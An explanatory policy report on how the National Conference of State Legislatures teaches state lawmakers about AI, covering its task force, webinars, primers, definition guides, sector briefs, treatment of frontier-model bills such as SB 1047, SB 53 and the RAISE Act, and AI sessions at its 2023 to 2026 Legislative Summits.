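# How the National Conference of State Legislatures Teaches Lawmakers About AI

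## What is NCSL, and by what means does it teach legislators about AI?

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) is a bipartisan organization whose members are the legislators and legislative staff of every US state, the District of Columbia and the territories. It was founded in 1975 and has offices in Denver and Washington. An Executive Committee governs it (NCSL, 2025). The committee's officers are legislators and senior legislative staff, and its August 2024 agenda included approving the organization's task forces (NCSL, 2024). The presidency has lately alternated between the parties. In the summer of 2025, Marcus Evans, an Illinois Democrat, succeeded Wayne Harper, a Utah Republican, and a Montana Republican was next in line.

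NCSL informs legislatures through research, training and meetings where members learn what other states have tried. It also represents them in Washington, where it defends state sovereignty and seeks protection from unfunded mandates and "unwarranted federal preemption," according to the mission statement in NCSL's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). Its lobbyists work from policy directives and resolutions that NCSL's standing committees recommend and its members adopt at the annual Legislative Summit, as NCSL's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) explains.

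Federal preemption occurs when a valid federal statute overrides a conflicting state law, or when Congress bars states from legislating in a whole field. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. NCSL campaigned against it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. NCSL later gave an award to ten senators, six Democrats and four Republicans, for helping remove it. NCSL's technology committee submitted an even firmer position to the July 2026 Summit. Its draft directive on AI, in NCSL's *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2026), opposes "any attempt" to preempt state AI policy, even one that might be warranted.

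The same draft calls for the federal government to require risk evaluations of the most advanced generative AI systems before their release, for instance to check whether they could help someone cause chemical, biological or nuclear harm. Such systems are usually called frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Laws usually define them by the amount of computation used to train them. A bill on frontier models puts duties on the companies that build them, whereas most state AI bills cover a particular use of AI, such as deepfakes in elections or software that screens job applicants.

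### Why legislators look outside for help

Most state legislatures meet for only part of the year. During session, a legislator's day includes committee hearings, constituents, advocacy groups, caucus meetings, staff briefings, and bill drafting, according to NASCIO's *Perspectives from Partners* (2016), an interview about NCSL by the association of state chief information officers. That leaves few hours for learning how a language model works. NCSL's staff chair estimates that there are about 33,000 legislative staff nationwide, but they have to cover every subject a state deals with. Future Caucus, a nonprofit for young elected officials, writes in *Twelve Young Lawmakers Join Forces to Shape State AI Policy* that many state legislators "lack access to deep technical expertise." The group was announcing its own AI task force at the time and had a reason to stress the need, though the number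 of bills supports it.

NCSL's January 2024 briefing, *State Legislation Update* (2024), counted at least 115 AI bills and resolutions introduced in 2023, of which legislatures enacted or adopted 27. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, from the tracking firm MultiState, counted fewer than 200 bills in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. Delaware Public Media's *Delaware lawmakers mull state response to AI at national legislator conference* (2026) puts the 2026 figure above 1,500 and cites a Stanford report's count of 150 AI laws passed in 2025. Pluribus News' *Pluribus AM* (2026) reported that 29 states had enacted another 109 by mid-July 2026. Trackers define AI bills differently, so the totals are rough, but part-time legislators who could ignore AI in 2022 now have to vote on it.

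### A cybersecurity task force becomes an AI task force

NCSL's specialist group on AI began as a Cyber Task Force, which was created in March 2016 according to NASCIO and in May according to NCSL. NASCIO says it was planned to last two years. It first met in Minneapolis on May 21, 2016. NCSL's summary of the meeting, *Cybersecurity Task Force Minneapolis MN Executive Committee Meeting* (2016), covers the readiness of state networks, the shortage of security workers and the dispute between Apple and the FBI over encryption, but not AI.

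The group continued past its two-year term, and by June 2023 AI came first on its agenda. Its meeting in Providence that month, still listed as NCSL's *Cybersecurity Task Force and Privacy Work Group* (2023), opened with "Anatomy of an Artificial Intelligence System," a session with Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College. Representatives of Oracle and Intuit then described practical uses of AI. NCSL (2023) was still using the old name on August 10, when it announced its first primer on AI regulation and said that the task force that contributed to it had 34 legislators and five legislative staff.

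Seven weeks later, the task force had a new name and met in Washington on September 28 and 29. The agenda, NCSL's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2023), lists talks by Microsoft, Google and the software industry association BSA, along with privacy officers from the governments of North Carolina and Texas and a session on AI in health. As in June, the co-chairs were Thomas Alexander, the Republican president of the South Carolina Senate, and Jacqui Irwin, a Democratic member of the California Assembly.

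More than 100 legislators, staff and private-sector sponsors attended the task force's meeting at the 2024 Summit in Louisville, NCSL's Tabin (2024) wrote in *NCSL's AI Task Force Expands Its Reach and Scope*. A White House official described how the Biden administration was carrying out its executive order on AI. Robert Rodriguez, a Colorado senator, explained how he helped pass his state's broad AI law, which aims at bias in automated decisions. A panel on AI in finance included the Consumer Federation of America and the American Bankers Association. The task force met again in Tampa in February 2025 with support from the NCSL Foundation, the charity through which sponsors give to NCSL, according to the agenda from NCSL (2025).

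Other parts of NCSL have since taken up AI. By January 2025, the committee that coordinates NCSL's work for legislative staff had an AI work group, according to NCSL's meeting book *Legislative Staff Coordinating Committee* (2025). For a 2026 meeting on health policy, NCSL scheduled a discussion of AI in behavioral health with Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, followed by an update on state bills from an NCSL policy specialist.

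### Meetings, webinars and training

The task force has only a few dozen people, so NCSL relies on larger channels to teach thousands of legislators. The biggest is the Legislative Summit. The July 2026 meeting in Chicago had a separate AI track and a keynote conversation with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton about AI's dangers. But Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, wrote mostly about lawmakers and staff looking for ways to bring AI into government faster in *At NCSL, Geoffrey Hinton Warns State Lawmakers Not to Buy Big Tech's...* (Hendrix, 2026).

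The webinars have the same split between governing AI and using it. On June 17, 2025, Shaw Talebi, a former Toyota data scientist who teaches AI online, led NCSL's *AI Essentials for State Legislatures* (2025). The practical class covered basic prompt writing and the use of tools such as ChatGPT and NotebookLM to research, summarize and rework documents. In NCSL's *A.I. Tips and Traps*, an undated recording, Patrick Barry of the University of Michigan Law School discusses good ways to use AI.

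On January 9, 2026, NCSL's *Understanding the AI EO* (2026) covered President Trump's executive order on AI and what it meant for state legislatures. The speakers were Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI; state senators James Maroney of Connecticut and Louis Blessing of Ohio; and Slade Bond, who heads public policy at the law firm Cuneo Gilbert & LaDuca. Barrie Tabin, a legislative director in the NCSL division that deals with the federal government, moderated, so the same person can both teach legislators about preemption and lobby on it. All three recordings are in NCSL's *Technology and Communications* video collection, which also includes sessions on cryptocurrency and on devices that slow down habitual speeders.

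Base Camp is an online conference, especially popular with staff, that NCSL started in 2020 during the pandemic. NCSL's *Base Camp 2026* (2026) includes a general session on AI bills across the states and the main trends of 2025 and 2026. In another, "Why Do We Need You Anymore?", a legislature's general counsel discusses the pros and cons of using AI in legislative work, including drafting bills.

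NCSL also trains staff in person. In October 2025 it brought 26 chiefs of staff from 21 states to Nashville for workshops on AI, management and human resources. AI is a small part of staff training so far. The three leading trainings of 2025 were on self-care, negotiation and communication styles.

### Testimony, research requests and the database

NCSL comes closest to an actual bill when its staff testify to legislative committees. On May 15, 2025, two of them, Chelsea Canada and Will Clark, briefed the Vermont House Committee on Energy and Digital Infrastructure. Their slides, *AI Regulation and AI Government Use* (2025), start with maps of the states that had introduced or enacted AI legislation, then cover Colorado's and Utah's broad laws, deepfakes, and the use of AI by state agencies and legislatures. They describe what states have done but don't recommend any bill. A chart groups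 the 2025 bills into seventeen categories, from private-sector use (202 bills) and government (154) down to energy (18). There is no category for frontier models, and the slides don't mention SB 1047, the California frontier model bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed eight months earlier.

Other briefings are narrower. In June 2025, Kuckuk, an NCSL elections specialist, briefed a Utah committee on the law on political deepfakes, using the slides *Deepfakes in Elections* (Kuckuk, 2025). Kuckuk also seems to have briefed an Arizona House committee on AI in March 2026, but the only account, Citizen Portal's *NCSL policy associate briefs Arizona committee on surge of state AI laws* (2026), is machine-written and gets the name wrong. If the summary is right, NCSL's standard talk covered frontier models by then, since it included SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for frontier model developers,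 along with laws from Colorado, Utah and Texas.

Briefings can also include advice. In April 2026, an Alaska legislator asked whether AI task forces were worth having, and NCSL's Darcy Cherry answered that they can be useful where a state needs authority to gather information, according to Citizen Portal's *NCSL expert says states are racing to regulate AI* (2026), another machine-written summary.

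Legislators and staff can ask NCSL's researchers questions at any time, and every state has an NCSL liaison who finds the right person to answer. At the Arizona hearing, for example, members asked about rights in a person's digital likeness and penalties for fake intimate images. The NCSL speaker offered to send exact citations and more detailed tracking later, according to Citizen Portal.

Much of this material comes from NCSL's AI legislation database, which has yearly listings for 2023, 2024 and 2025 and a single listing for 2019 to 2022. It is one of the bill-tracking databases that NCSL keeps on more than 40 topics, and legislators can use it to check whether another state has tried an idea.

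NCSL's podcast, "Our American States," has a looser connection with AI. Irwin appeared on it as co-chair of the task force, when the task force focused on cybersecurity, to talk about election interference and online privacy. Tabin discussed the AI moratorium on another organization's podcast, NASCIO's *AI, States, and a 10-Year Freeze*.

NCSL introduced its newest channel, an AI chatbot named Nora, at the Chicago Summit. Nora has the persona of a dog and answers questions using the material on NCSL's website.

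### How many people the teaching reaches

NCSL publishes annual figures on its reach, but they cover all subjects and include no separate count for AI.

| Channel (all subjects) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summit attendance | 5,584 | 9,111 |
| Base Camp registrants | 2,013 | 12,305 |
| Other webinar registrations | 2,543 | 3,895 |
| Research requests completed | 2,661 | 2,505 |
| Committee testimonies | 34 | 23 |
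| Legislators and staff at those testimonies | 806 | 960 |
| Average podcast listeners per episode | 1,000 | 750 |
| Website page views | 12.6 million | 8.5 million |

The AI share is probably modest. The AI database was not among NCSL's five most-viewed databases in 2025, when the one on public health legislation ranked first, and technology was not among the five most-viewed topics on the website. Some of NCSL's figures are also hard to interpret. Base Camp registrations rose sixfold in a year, but NCSL doesn't explain why, and people who register for an online event may never watch it. For 2024, NCSL reports 34 committee testimonies in one place and more than 70 "state policy testimonies" in another.

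Attendance is also a poor measure of learning. The closest measure is a survey after the 2025 Summit, in which 70% of legislators said they had learned more about policy issues and 59% said they had discovered new ideas from other states. These results are self-reported, and the published figures do not separate AI from other topics on the program.

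## What do NCSL's written materials say about AI and about frontier model bills?

NCSL's written materials explain AI mainly through its uses, such as hiring, lending, policing, elections and government services. They contain far less about frontier models or catastrophic risk, which US bills usually define as harm on the scale of dozens of deaths or a billion dollars in damage. NCSL's fullest explanation of SB 1047 appears to be a passage in a news article where a speaker from a private company describes the bill in two sentences.

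### The 2023 primer

NCSL published its primer, *Approaches to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, in August 2023, a little over eight months after ChatGPT's release. NCSL staff members Erlinda Doherty, Susan Frederick and Heather Morton wrote it with input from the task force's work group. According to its abstract, task force members saw a need for "intense education efforts" on AI. The primer proposes language for defining AI, surveys state and federal action, and presents private-sector frameworks for governing the technology. It also weighs the benefits and risks of AI in fields such as financial services, criminal justice, employment and transportation, according to NCSL.

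Most of the benefits are gains in speed or accuracy. According to Route Fifty's *Regulate AI?*, the primer predicts that AI will make investing, loan applications and retirement planning "more efficient, less emotional and more analytic." It also says gunshot detection and crime mapping could help police solve crimes faster. Route Fifty's other examples include fraud prevention, medical algorithms that could keep patients out of the hospital, and systems that help cars brake and change lanes.

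This account presents bias as the main risk and attributes it to the people who design AI, who "make decisions that are based on emotions." That explanation fits software with hand-written rules, but machine learning systems also pick up bias from their training data, even when their designers are careful. A legislator who wants to prevent discrimination therefore has to ask about the data and test results.

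The survey of state law shows AI legislation increasing. In 2020, at least 15 states considered AI measures, but only Massachusetts and Utah passed any. In 2023, at least 25 states had considered them by August, and 14 had passed them. Some laws protected people's rights. Colorado barred insurers in 2021 from using algorithms that discriminate unfairly, and Connecticut ordered a review in 2023 of whether state agencies' AI leads to discrimination. Other laws promoted AI. Mississippi required schools to teach it, and Maryland set up grants to help smaller manufacturers adopt it. Most of the measures that passed simply created task forces.

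The paper listed several options for legislatures that wanted to do more. A state could regulate a specific use, such as hiring. It could make agencies check whether their AI treats some groups differently without justification, or require employers to tell applicants when AI is involved. It could hold off on new rules and see how existing law works in areas such as housing and health care.

Pluribus News' *NCSL report aims to help lawmakers navigate AI* describes two firmer recommendations, that states settle on a common definition of AI and that they begin to weigh their role in regulating it. The primer also warns that "we are in a time of urgency." But Whitney Westerfield, a Kentucky Republican on the task force, told reporters that lawmakers did not have to act quickly on AI. Westerfield feared that legislators were rushing into policy decisions without knowing the technology's benefits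 and risks.

Neither NCSL's announcement nor the press coverage mentions catastrophic risk or special rules for the largest models. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives had already signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But SB 1047 was still six months from introduction, so there was little state law on frontier models for a primer to cover.

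### The search for a common definition

The call for a common definition is practical, because the definition determines which systems a law covers. Stateline's *What is artificial intelligence?* (2023) reported that every state that had defined AI in legislation did so differently, and it cited the primer on the trouble this causes. A Louisiana resolution described AI as something that "combines computer science and robust datasets." North Dakota's law only made clear that AI is not a person.

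Some experts doubted that legislators needed a definition of AI. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution told Stateline that a core set of rules should apply to any program that uses automated systems, whatever its purpose or algorithm. This can work for hiring software, where the state can regulate the hiring decision, but it works less well for frontier models, because the law has to specify which models it covers before anyone has decided how to use them.

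A year after the primer, NCSL's *State Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Related Terms Definition Examples* (2024) still reported no consensus on how to define AI. It describes AI as "the use of computer systems to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence." Most of the page reproduces legal texts, which partly agree. Maryland, Michigan and Utah borrow from a 2020 federal law that defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Colorado's broad AI law covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. Texas also requires that a system be able to learn and adapt its behavior, so a company might argue that a model whose training has ended falls outside the definition.

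Related terms vary even more. Maryland's "algorithmic decision system" includes decisions on paper, while California's "automated decision system" excludes calculators and spam filters. The page saves bill drafters a lot of searching, but NCSL doesn't explain the consequences of choosing one wording over another.

None of the state definitions covers frontier models, because NCSL included only enacted or adopted measures and no state had a frontier model law in August 2024. The closest entry is the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in President Biden's October 2023 executive order. It covered broadly trained models that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) and could perform well at tasks posing serious risks to security or public health. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

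NCSL's staff also taught this material in person. On August 9, 2024, Chelsea Canada briefed an Oregon legislative task force using the slides *Artificial Intelligence Definitions* (2024). The slides show the 2020 federal definition of AI alongside those of Connecticut, Texas and the European Union, and refer legislators to the primer for more. Another slide lists types of AI: narrow AI, natural language processing, computer vision, machine learning, robotics and general AI.

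These types overlap. ChatGPT, for example, processes natural language and is a product of machine learning. The slide describes general AI as able to do any intellectual task a person can, and as "still theoretical and doesn't exist yet." That leaves out the general-purpose models that already existed, which could write code, summarize laws and answer questions about biology but couldn't match people at everything. Such models are the subject of frontier model bills such as SB 1047, which California's legislature passed later that month.

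### Sector briefs, the toolkit and the 2025 slides

In the fall of 2024, NCSL published several briefs on AI in particular fields. The one on elections came out in September, less than two months before the presidential vote (NCSL, 2024). Another explains how police use AI to draft reports from body camera footage and how removing details about race from case files could reduce bias in charging.

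The October brief, *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (Hooshidary, Canada and Jacquinot, 2024), discusses biased hiring tools, surveillance of employees, data breaches and automation. It cites a study by the job site Indeed, which rated nearly 20% of its listed jobs as highly exposed to generative AI, meaning the technology was good or excellent at 80% or more of the skills in the posting. The brief also describes AI as a way to raise productivity and create new kinds of work.

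Much of the brief consists of examples a legislator could copy. Illinois requires employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyze a video interview. Maryland requires consent for facial recognition in job interviews. New Jersey created a tax credit for AI companies that add jobs, while a New York bill would have denied film production credits to companies that used AI to replace workers. The brief advises policymakers to reduce bias, protect privacy and limit job losses while keeping new opportunities open, but it doesn't recommend a particular law.

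The November brief, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Hooshidary, Canada and Clark, 2024), covers government's own use of AI and reports that legislators considered more than 150 bills on the subject in 2024. It explains two main tools. An inventory lists the AI systems that agencies use, and an impact assessment examines whether a system could harm people, often before an agency deploys it. Washington reviewed 8,379 applications for its 2023 inventory and identified 129 as automated decision systems. Connecticut requires both a yearly inventory and an assessment for unlawful discrimination before deployment.

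This brief mentions large-scale dangers only in passing. For example, it cites a California executive order that told agencies to analyze how generative AI could threaten the state's energy infrastructure, and a US Senate bill for a voluntary database of AI-related cybersecurity incidents. It also has a photograph of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell at a Senate hearing. Amodei warned at the hearing that AI could soon help more people carry out biological attacks, but the caption gives only the hearing's general topic, oversight of AI.

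NCSL's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2024) collects such resources under nine headings. Seven cover particular subjects: data privacy, legislative use, justice, education, elections, health and workforce. A legislator interested in frontier models would have to try "General" or "Artificial Intelligence Governance and Regulation." The introduction mentions deepfakes and bias in automated decisions as reasons for concern.

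By September 2025, the RAISE Act had passed New York's legislature and SB 53 was close to passing California's. NCSL's *AI Legislation Trends Across the States* (2025), a set of slides for state arts agencies, mentions neither. The slides include laws on copyright and on copying a performer's voice, as suits their audience, but they also contain NCSL's general chart of 2025 AI bills. The chart has the same seventeen categories that NCSL staff had shown in Vermont in May, and none of them is for frontier models. Bills on private-sector use had grown from 202 to 475, and the smallest category, judicial use, had 31.

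One reason could be that there are few such bills. *The State of State AI* (2025), by the data privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, put 2.9% of the state AI bills it charted in a category for frontier and foundation models and 14.6% in one for government use. By that measure, NCSL's emphasis on uses roughly matches what legislatures were working on. But the small number of bills can't fully explain the missing category, because NCSL's chart has a category for judicial use, which makes up only about 1.4% of its entries. A count of bills also understates the effect of a single California law on frontier models, since several of the leading developers have their headquarters there.

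### NCSL's article on SB 1047

*Balancing Act* (2024), an article by NCSL senior editor Mark Wolf, reports on a talk at that summer's Legislative Summit. NCSL published it on October 14, two weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The article quotes the speaker, Evi Fuelle, the global policy director at Credo AI, which helps companies govern their AI and sponsors the NCSL Foundation. Fuelle described SB 1047 as one of California's draft regulations on automated decision-making, then listed three of its requirements: third-party testing of models, the ability to shut them down, and yearly certification of compliance. Wolf added a note about the veto.

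The list is broadly correct. A developer would have needed the ability to shut a model down completely before training it, and would have had to send California's attorney general a signed statement of compliance each year. "Third-party model testing" is less exact, because the final bill left testing largely to developers. It required them to hire an outside auditor each year, starting in 2026, to check whether they were following the law.

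SB 1047 was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, but Fuelle's article slightly misstates the title, writing "Systems" instead of "Models." Grouping the bill with automated decision-making is a more serious mistake. Rules on automated decisions protect people from unfair treatment when software helps decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment, while SB 1047 addressed the risk that a very powerful model could contribute to a disaster. Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Unveils Report on Emerging Trends in U.S. State AI Regulation* separates the two, with laws on consequential decisions in one group and laws on particular technologies, including frontier models, in another.

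Fuelle's summary also leaves out which models the bill covered. Until 2027, the bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and to some costly modified versions of them. Without those figures, a legislator can't tell that the bill covered a small number of very large developers rather than every company that uses AI.

The article doesn't explain what the bill was meant to prevent, either. SB 1047 defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also covered comparable harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Fuelle lists risks such as plagiarism, a chatbot that recommends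 glue on pizza, job losses and election deepfakes, but no mass-casualty attacks.

The article also omits liability, which was central to the dispute over the bill. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. A news article about a talk can't cover everything in a bill, but legislators in other states would have needed these details to decide whether to introduce a similar one.

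### What a briefing on frontier model laws would have to explain

NCSL doesn't appear to have published a separate briefing on SB 1047, the RAISE Act or SB 53. A useful one would explain why these bills regulate models and not just uses. A law on how businesses may use AI does little to stop someone from using a model to help build a biological weapon, because the attacker won't comply with it. The developer, however, can test the model and add safeguards before release. Legislators use training computation to decide which models to cover because developers can measure it in advance and because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. It is a rough measure, since better methods can make a smaller model just as dangerous. Newsom similarly argued in his veto message that smaller, specialized models could be as dangerous as those SB 1047 covered, and that the bill ignored whether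 a system was used in a high-risk setting. A briefing would also need to describe each bill's duties and penalties and discuss whether a state should act before Congress does.

The later laws rely more on disclosure. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report safety incidents to state officials, an approach that Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls "trust but verify." The RAISE Act originally used the same computing and cost thresholds as SB 1047, but the final version adopts the scope of California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Hochul signed the amended text on March 27, 2026, as reported in Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

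| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations; most duties fall on developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same scope as SB 53 |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports |
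| Deadline to report incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The definition of the harm has also changed. Current US bills define it as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. A legislator who knows only the article on Fuelle's talk might therefore expect a frontier model law to require outside testing and a shutdown capability, but California's and New York's laws mostly require companies to publish their own safety plans and report incidents.

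Illinois's SB 315, the third state law on frontier models, follows the California and New York transparency rules but also revives an idea from SB 1047 by requiring outside audits from 2028. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, reports in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026, chatbots, kids, and high-risk* (2026) that OpenAI endorsed the bill after opposing similar earlier efforts. OpenAI called the process a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows. If that is right, legislators elsewhere may need to understand these three laws even if they never write one of their own.

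## What have lawmakers heard about AI at the Legislative Summits?

At the Legislative Summits, lawmakers have mostly heard about jobs, elections, children, bias and the use of AI in government, which are also the main subjects of NCSL's written materials. The program grew from two known AI sessions in 2023 to a separate AI track in 2026, when Geoffrey Hinton warned a packed ballroom about the dangers of AI as a whole. Journalists and attendees have described only some of the sessions, and the only discussion of a frontier model bill in their accounts is Evi Fuelle's brief summary of SB 1047 in 2024.

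### Indianapolis, 2023

The Indianapolis Summit opened on August 14, 2023, four days after NCSL published its primer. *National Conference of State Legislatures Examines Impact of AI* (2023), a note from the law firm Akin, lists two AI sessions, one on how AI could affect businesses and governments and the other a training session on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time.

Hundreds of people came to a Tuesday discussion of AI regulation, spilling into the hallway, according to Axios' *State lawmakers want tougher regulation of AI technology* (2023). James Maroney of Connecticut moderated, and the speakers were Chloe Autio of the Cantellus Group, a technology advisory firm, and Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services. Amazon sponsored the panel, according to Bloomberg Law's *Build Trust in AI Now or Risk Policy Backlash, Tech Leaders Told* (2023). LexisNexis' *State Regulation of AI in the Spotlight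 at 2023 NCSL Legislative Summit* (2023) describes what seems to be the same session, "Artificial Intelligence: Are We Ready?", but lists a different Amazon employee, Diya Wynn.

The panel favored some regulation, as long as it was narrow enough that "we don't lose the good." (Axios credits the phrase to Autio, and Bloomberg Law credits it to Foster.) Foster said most current uses of AI are mundane, such as blurring the background of a Zoom call. She thought companies should tell people when they are dealing with AI, and that people might also need to know whether they can appeal an automated decision to a human. Maroney suggested watermarks for AI-generated images and video. Autio told the lawmakers that, given the politics in Washington, many of these questions would be "in your hands to solve."

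Stephen Meeks, a Republican legislator from Arkansas, had a more basic complaint. He had asked a chatbot, apparently Bard, to name the first female governor of Arkansas, and it answered Hillary Clinton, whose husband had been governor. The correct answer is Sarah Huckabee Sanders, who had taken office that January.

Google sent Beth Tsai, a director from its search and trust and safety teams, to the session "The Masters of Bard: An AI Training." Illinois state senator Dan McConchie moderated. His announcement, *Senator McConchie to Host The Masters of Bard* (2023), describes a discussion of AI's benefits and "cautions."

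LexisNexis, which sells bill-tracking software, published five takeaways from the AI sessions. One was that lawmakers should regulate the effects of AI and avoid technical details, which would soon be out of date. This advice is reasonable for a law on hiring software but harder to follow for a law on frontier models. California and New York identify those models by the amount of computation used to train them, a technical measure that could become outdated.

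### Louisville, 2024

By the August 2024 Summit in Louisville, AI was a featured topic, but reports differed on how many sessions covered it. Pluribus News' *AI takes center stage at NCSL summit* counted eight and separately mentioned that two NCSL task forces would discuss AI at their own meetings. Clark (2024), in *AI at NCSL Summit, AI Enactments in IL & More*, counted ten, possibly including those two meetings. Stover and Kano's *Lawmakers urged to be aware of AI use, potential for abuse* reported "nearly a dozen."

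Robert Rodriguez, whose broad AI law had passed in Colorado that spring, moderated a panel on AI's opportunities and challenges. Afterwards, he told Pluribus News (*Lawmakers explore AI benefits, risks at national summit*, 2024) that states had acted too late on data privacy, and that the longer they waited on AI, the more companies would defend their habits as the way they had always done things. Fuelle of Credo AI, who spoke on the panel, argued that rules help companies, which want certainty before they adopt AI at scale and can point to standards when they claim to be acting responsibly.

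The session on elections covered robocalls that a political consultant sent to New Hampshire voters in January 2024. In the calls, a fake version of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. David Scanlan, New Hampshire's Republican secretary of state, said the attorney general had quickly and publicly called the message misinformation, and that Scanlan's office had repeated this all day. Scanlan believed any effect was too small to change the result. Cait Conley of the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that Russia, China and Iran could use AI for similar purposes. She advised states to move local election websites to ".gov" addresses, which are free, so that voters know which sites to trust.

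In an informal poll after one session, presumably this one, 87% of attendees said their state's laws were not adequate to deter AI's threat to elections. The summary at the top of State Affairs' *NCSL*, the original version of Stover and Kano's story, leaves out the words "after one session," so a reader could think the figure covers the whole Summit. The story doesn't give the number of people who answered. The respondents had chosen to attend the session, so they may have been more worried than other legislators.

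The opening speaker, Jennifer Pahlka, focused more on what AI could do for government. Pahlka founded Code for America, a nonprofit that works on government technology, and was a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, a think tank. She proposed using AI to simplify rules such as unemployment insurance codes, which are so long and complex that state employees lose time working through them. She also compared AI to an intern, whose work someone more senior should always check.

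A panel on AI in government discussed the same theme. In NCSL's own account, *The Right Tool for the Job Might Be AI*, Ryckman (2024) reports that Maroney divided uses of AI by risk. Scheduling and summarizing are low-risk, while helping to make decisions about people is riskier. As an example of a riskier use, Maroney described a Spanish algorithm that rated a domestic abuser as low-risk before he killed his victim. Maroney wanted a person to be able to override such a rating. Alexi Madon of IBM made a similar point using the example of a screwdriver. A mistake in assembling a desk with one might hurt your knee, but a mistake in a car engine could cause a crash. Jamia McDonald of the consulting firm Deloitte told states to decide what problem they wanted to solve before choosing a tool.

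NCSL had also scheduled Amanda Ballantyne, who directs the AFL-CIO labor federation's technology institute, for a session on preparing workers for AI. Christian Moriarty, a professor of ethics and law at St. Petersburg College, planned to warn lawmakers about biased decisions, false answers and the risk of private information ending up in training data.

Ben Williams, an associate director at NCSL, told Stover and Kano that all this followed requests from legislators for more information about AI, and that NCSL was "trying to deliver as best we can."

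### Boston, 2025

The 2025 Summit was much larger, with more than 9,000 people, but Pluribus News' *Lawmakers debate state AI regulation, innovation at national summit* counted only "at least six" AI panels. The decline may not be real, since outlets count differently. AI also competed with other topics: one of the biggest sessions was a standing-room-only panel on how President Trump's tax bill would affect states, according to Axios' *State-level bigwigs invade the Seaport for national conference* (2025).

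The most detailed account comes from a member of the Welsh parliament, the only legislator from the United Kingdom who attended. Senedd's *Report on the NCSL Legislative Summit 2025, Boston* (2025) describes a session on AI regulation that compared four states:

- Utah had chosen not to regulate the development of models, on the grounds that development is global, and instead required companies to disclose AI in areas such as health care and finance.
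- Virginia had "legislated for algorithmic impact assessments" to detect bias.
- Arkansas required a person to make the final decision when government uses AI.
- Massachusetts had put $100 million into an AI hub.

The Virginia example is probably wrong. Virginia's legislature passed a bill that required impact assessments, but Governor Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025. Either a speaker left out the veto or the listener missed it. A legislator with the same notes might have tried to copy a bill that had never become law.

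Utah left model development alone because companies can train a model anywhere. A state can still put duties on developers of frontier models used there, as New York's legislature had done two months earlier when it passed the RAISE Act. The Welsh report doesn't mention the RAISE Act or SB 53, which was then before California's legislature. According to the report, the session's lesson was to "legislate narrowly, pilot widely" and to remember that doing nothing is also a choice.

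Another panel covered AI inside legislatures. Technology staff from Minnesota showed how a small team could get more done with AI, and speakers from Washington State explained why a legislature should write rules for acceptable use before employees start using AI on their own. Speakers repeatedly compared AI to power tools. A session on children dealt mainly with phones and social media.

At a session on AI and robotics, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution said that the people who build AI are often not experts in the fields where others use it, such as medicine and education. As a result, according to AFT-Maryland's *NCSL 2025* (2025), the systems can give flawed answers without passing the kind of tests human work does, such as clinical trials or peer review. AFT-Maryland, a teachers' union, worries that governments will use AI to cut payrolls. Its national president, Randi Weingarten,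 spoke at another session about career and technical education as preparation for jobs that AI will change.

NCSL's health innovation task force met the day before the Summit opened. Its agenda covered the use of AI in drug discovery and clinical trials, and the state's role in encouraging safe AI tools (NCSL, 2025).

### Chicago, 2026

More than a thousand state lawmakers were due in Chicago for the Summit of July 27 to 29, 2026, according to Pluribus News' *AI to take center stage at legislator conference*. Accounts of this Summit are the first to mention a separate AI track, though they don't include the number of sessions.

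The main event was Tuesday's keynote conversation, which Pluribus News' *AI’s promise and peril loom over lawmakers’ Chicago gathering* lists as "The Promise and Peril of AI." Republican Utah state representative Paul Cutler interviewed Hinton, who won a 2024 Nobel Prize for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hendrix reported that Hinton told the audience nobody knows what the future will be like, and named mass unemployment, unreliable information and the concentration of power among the main concerns.

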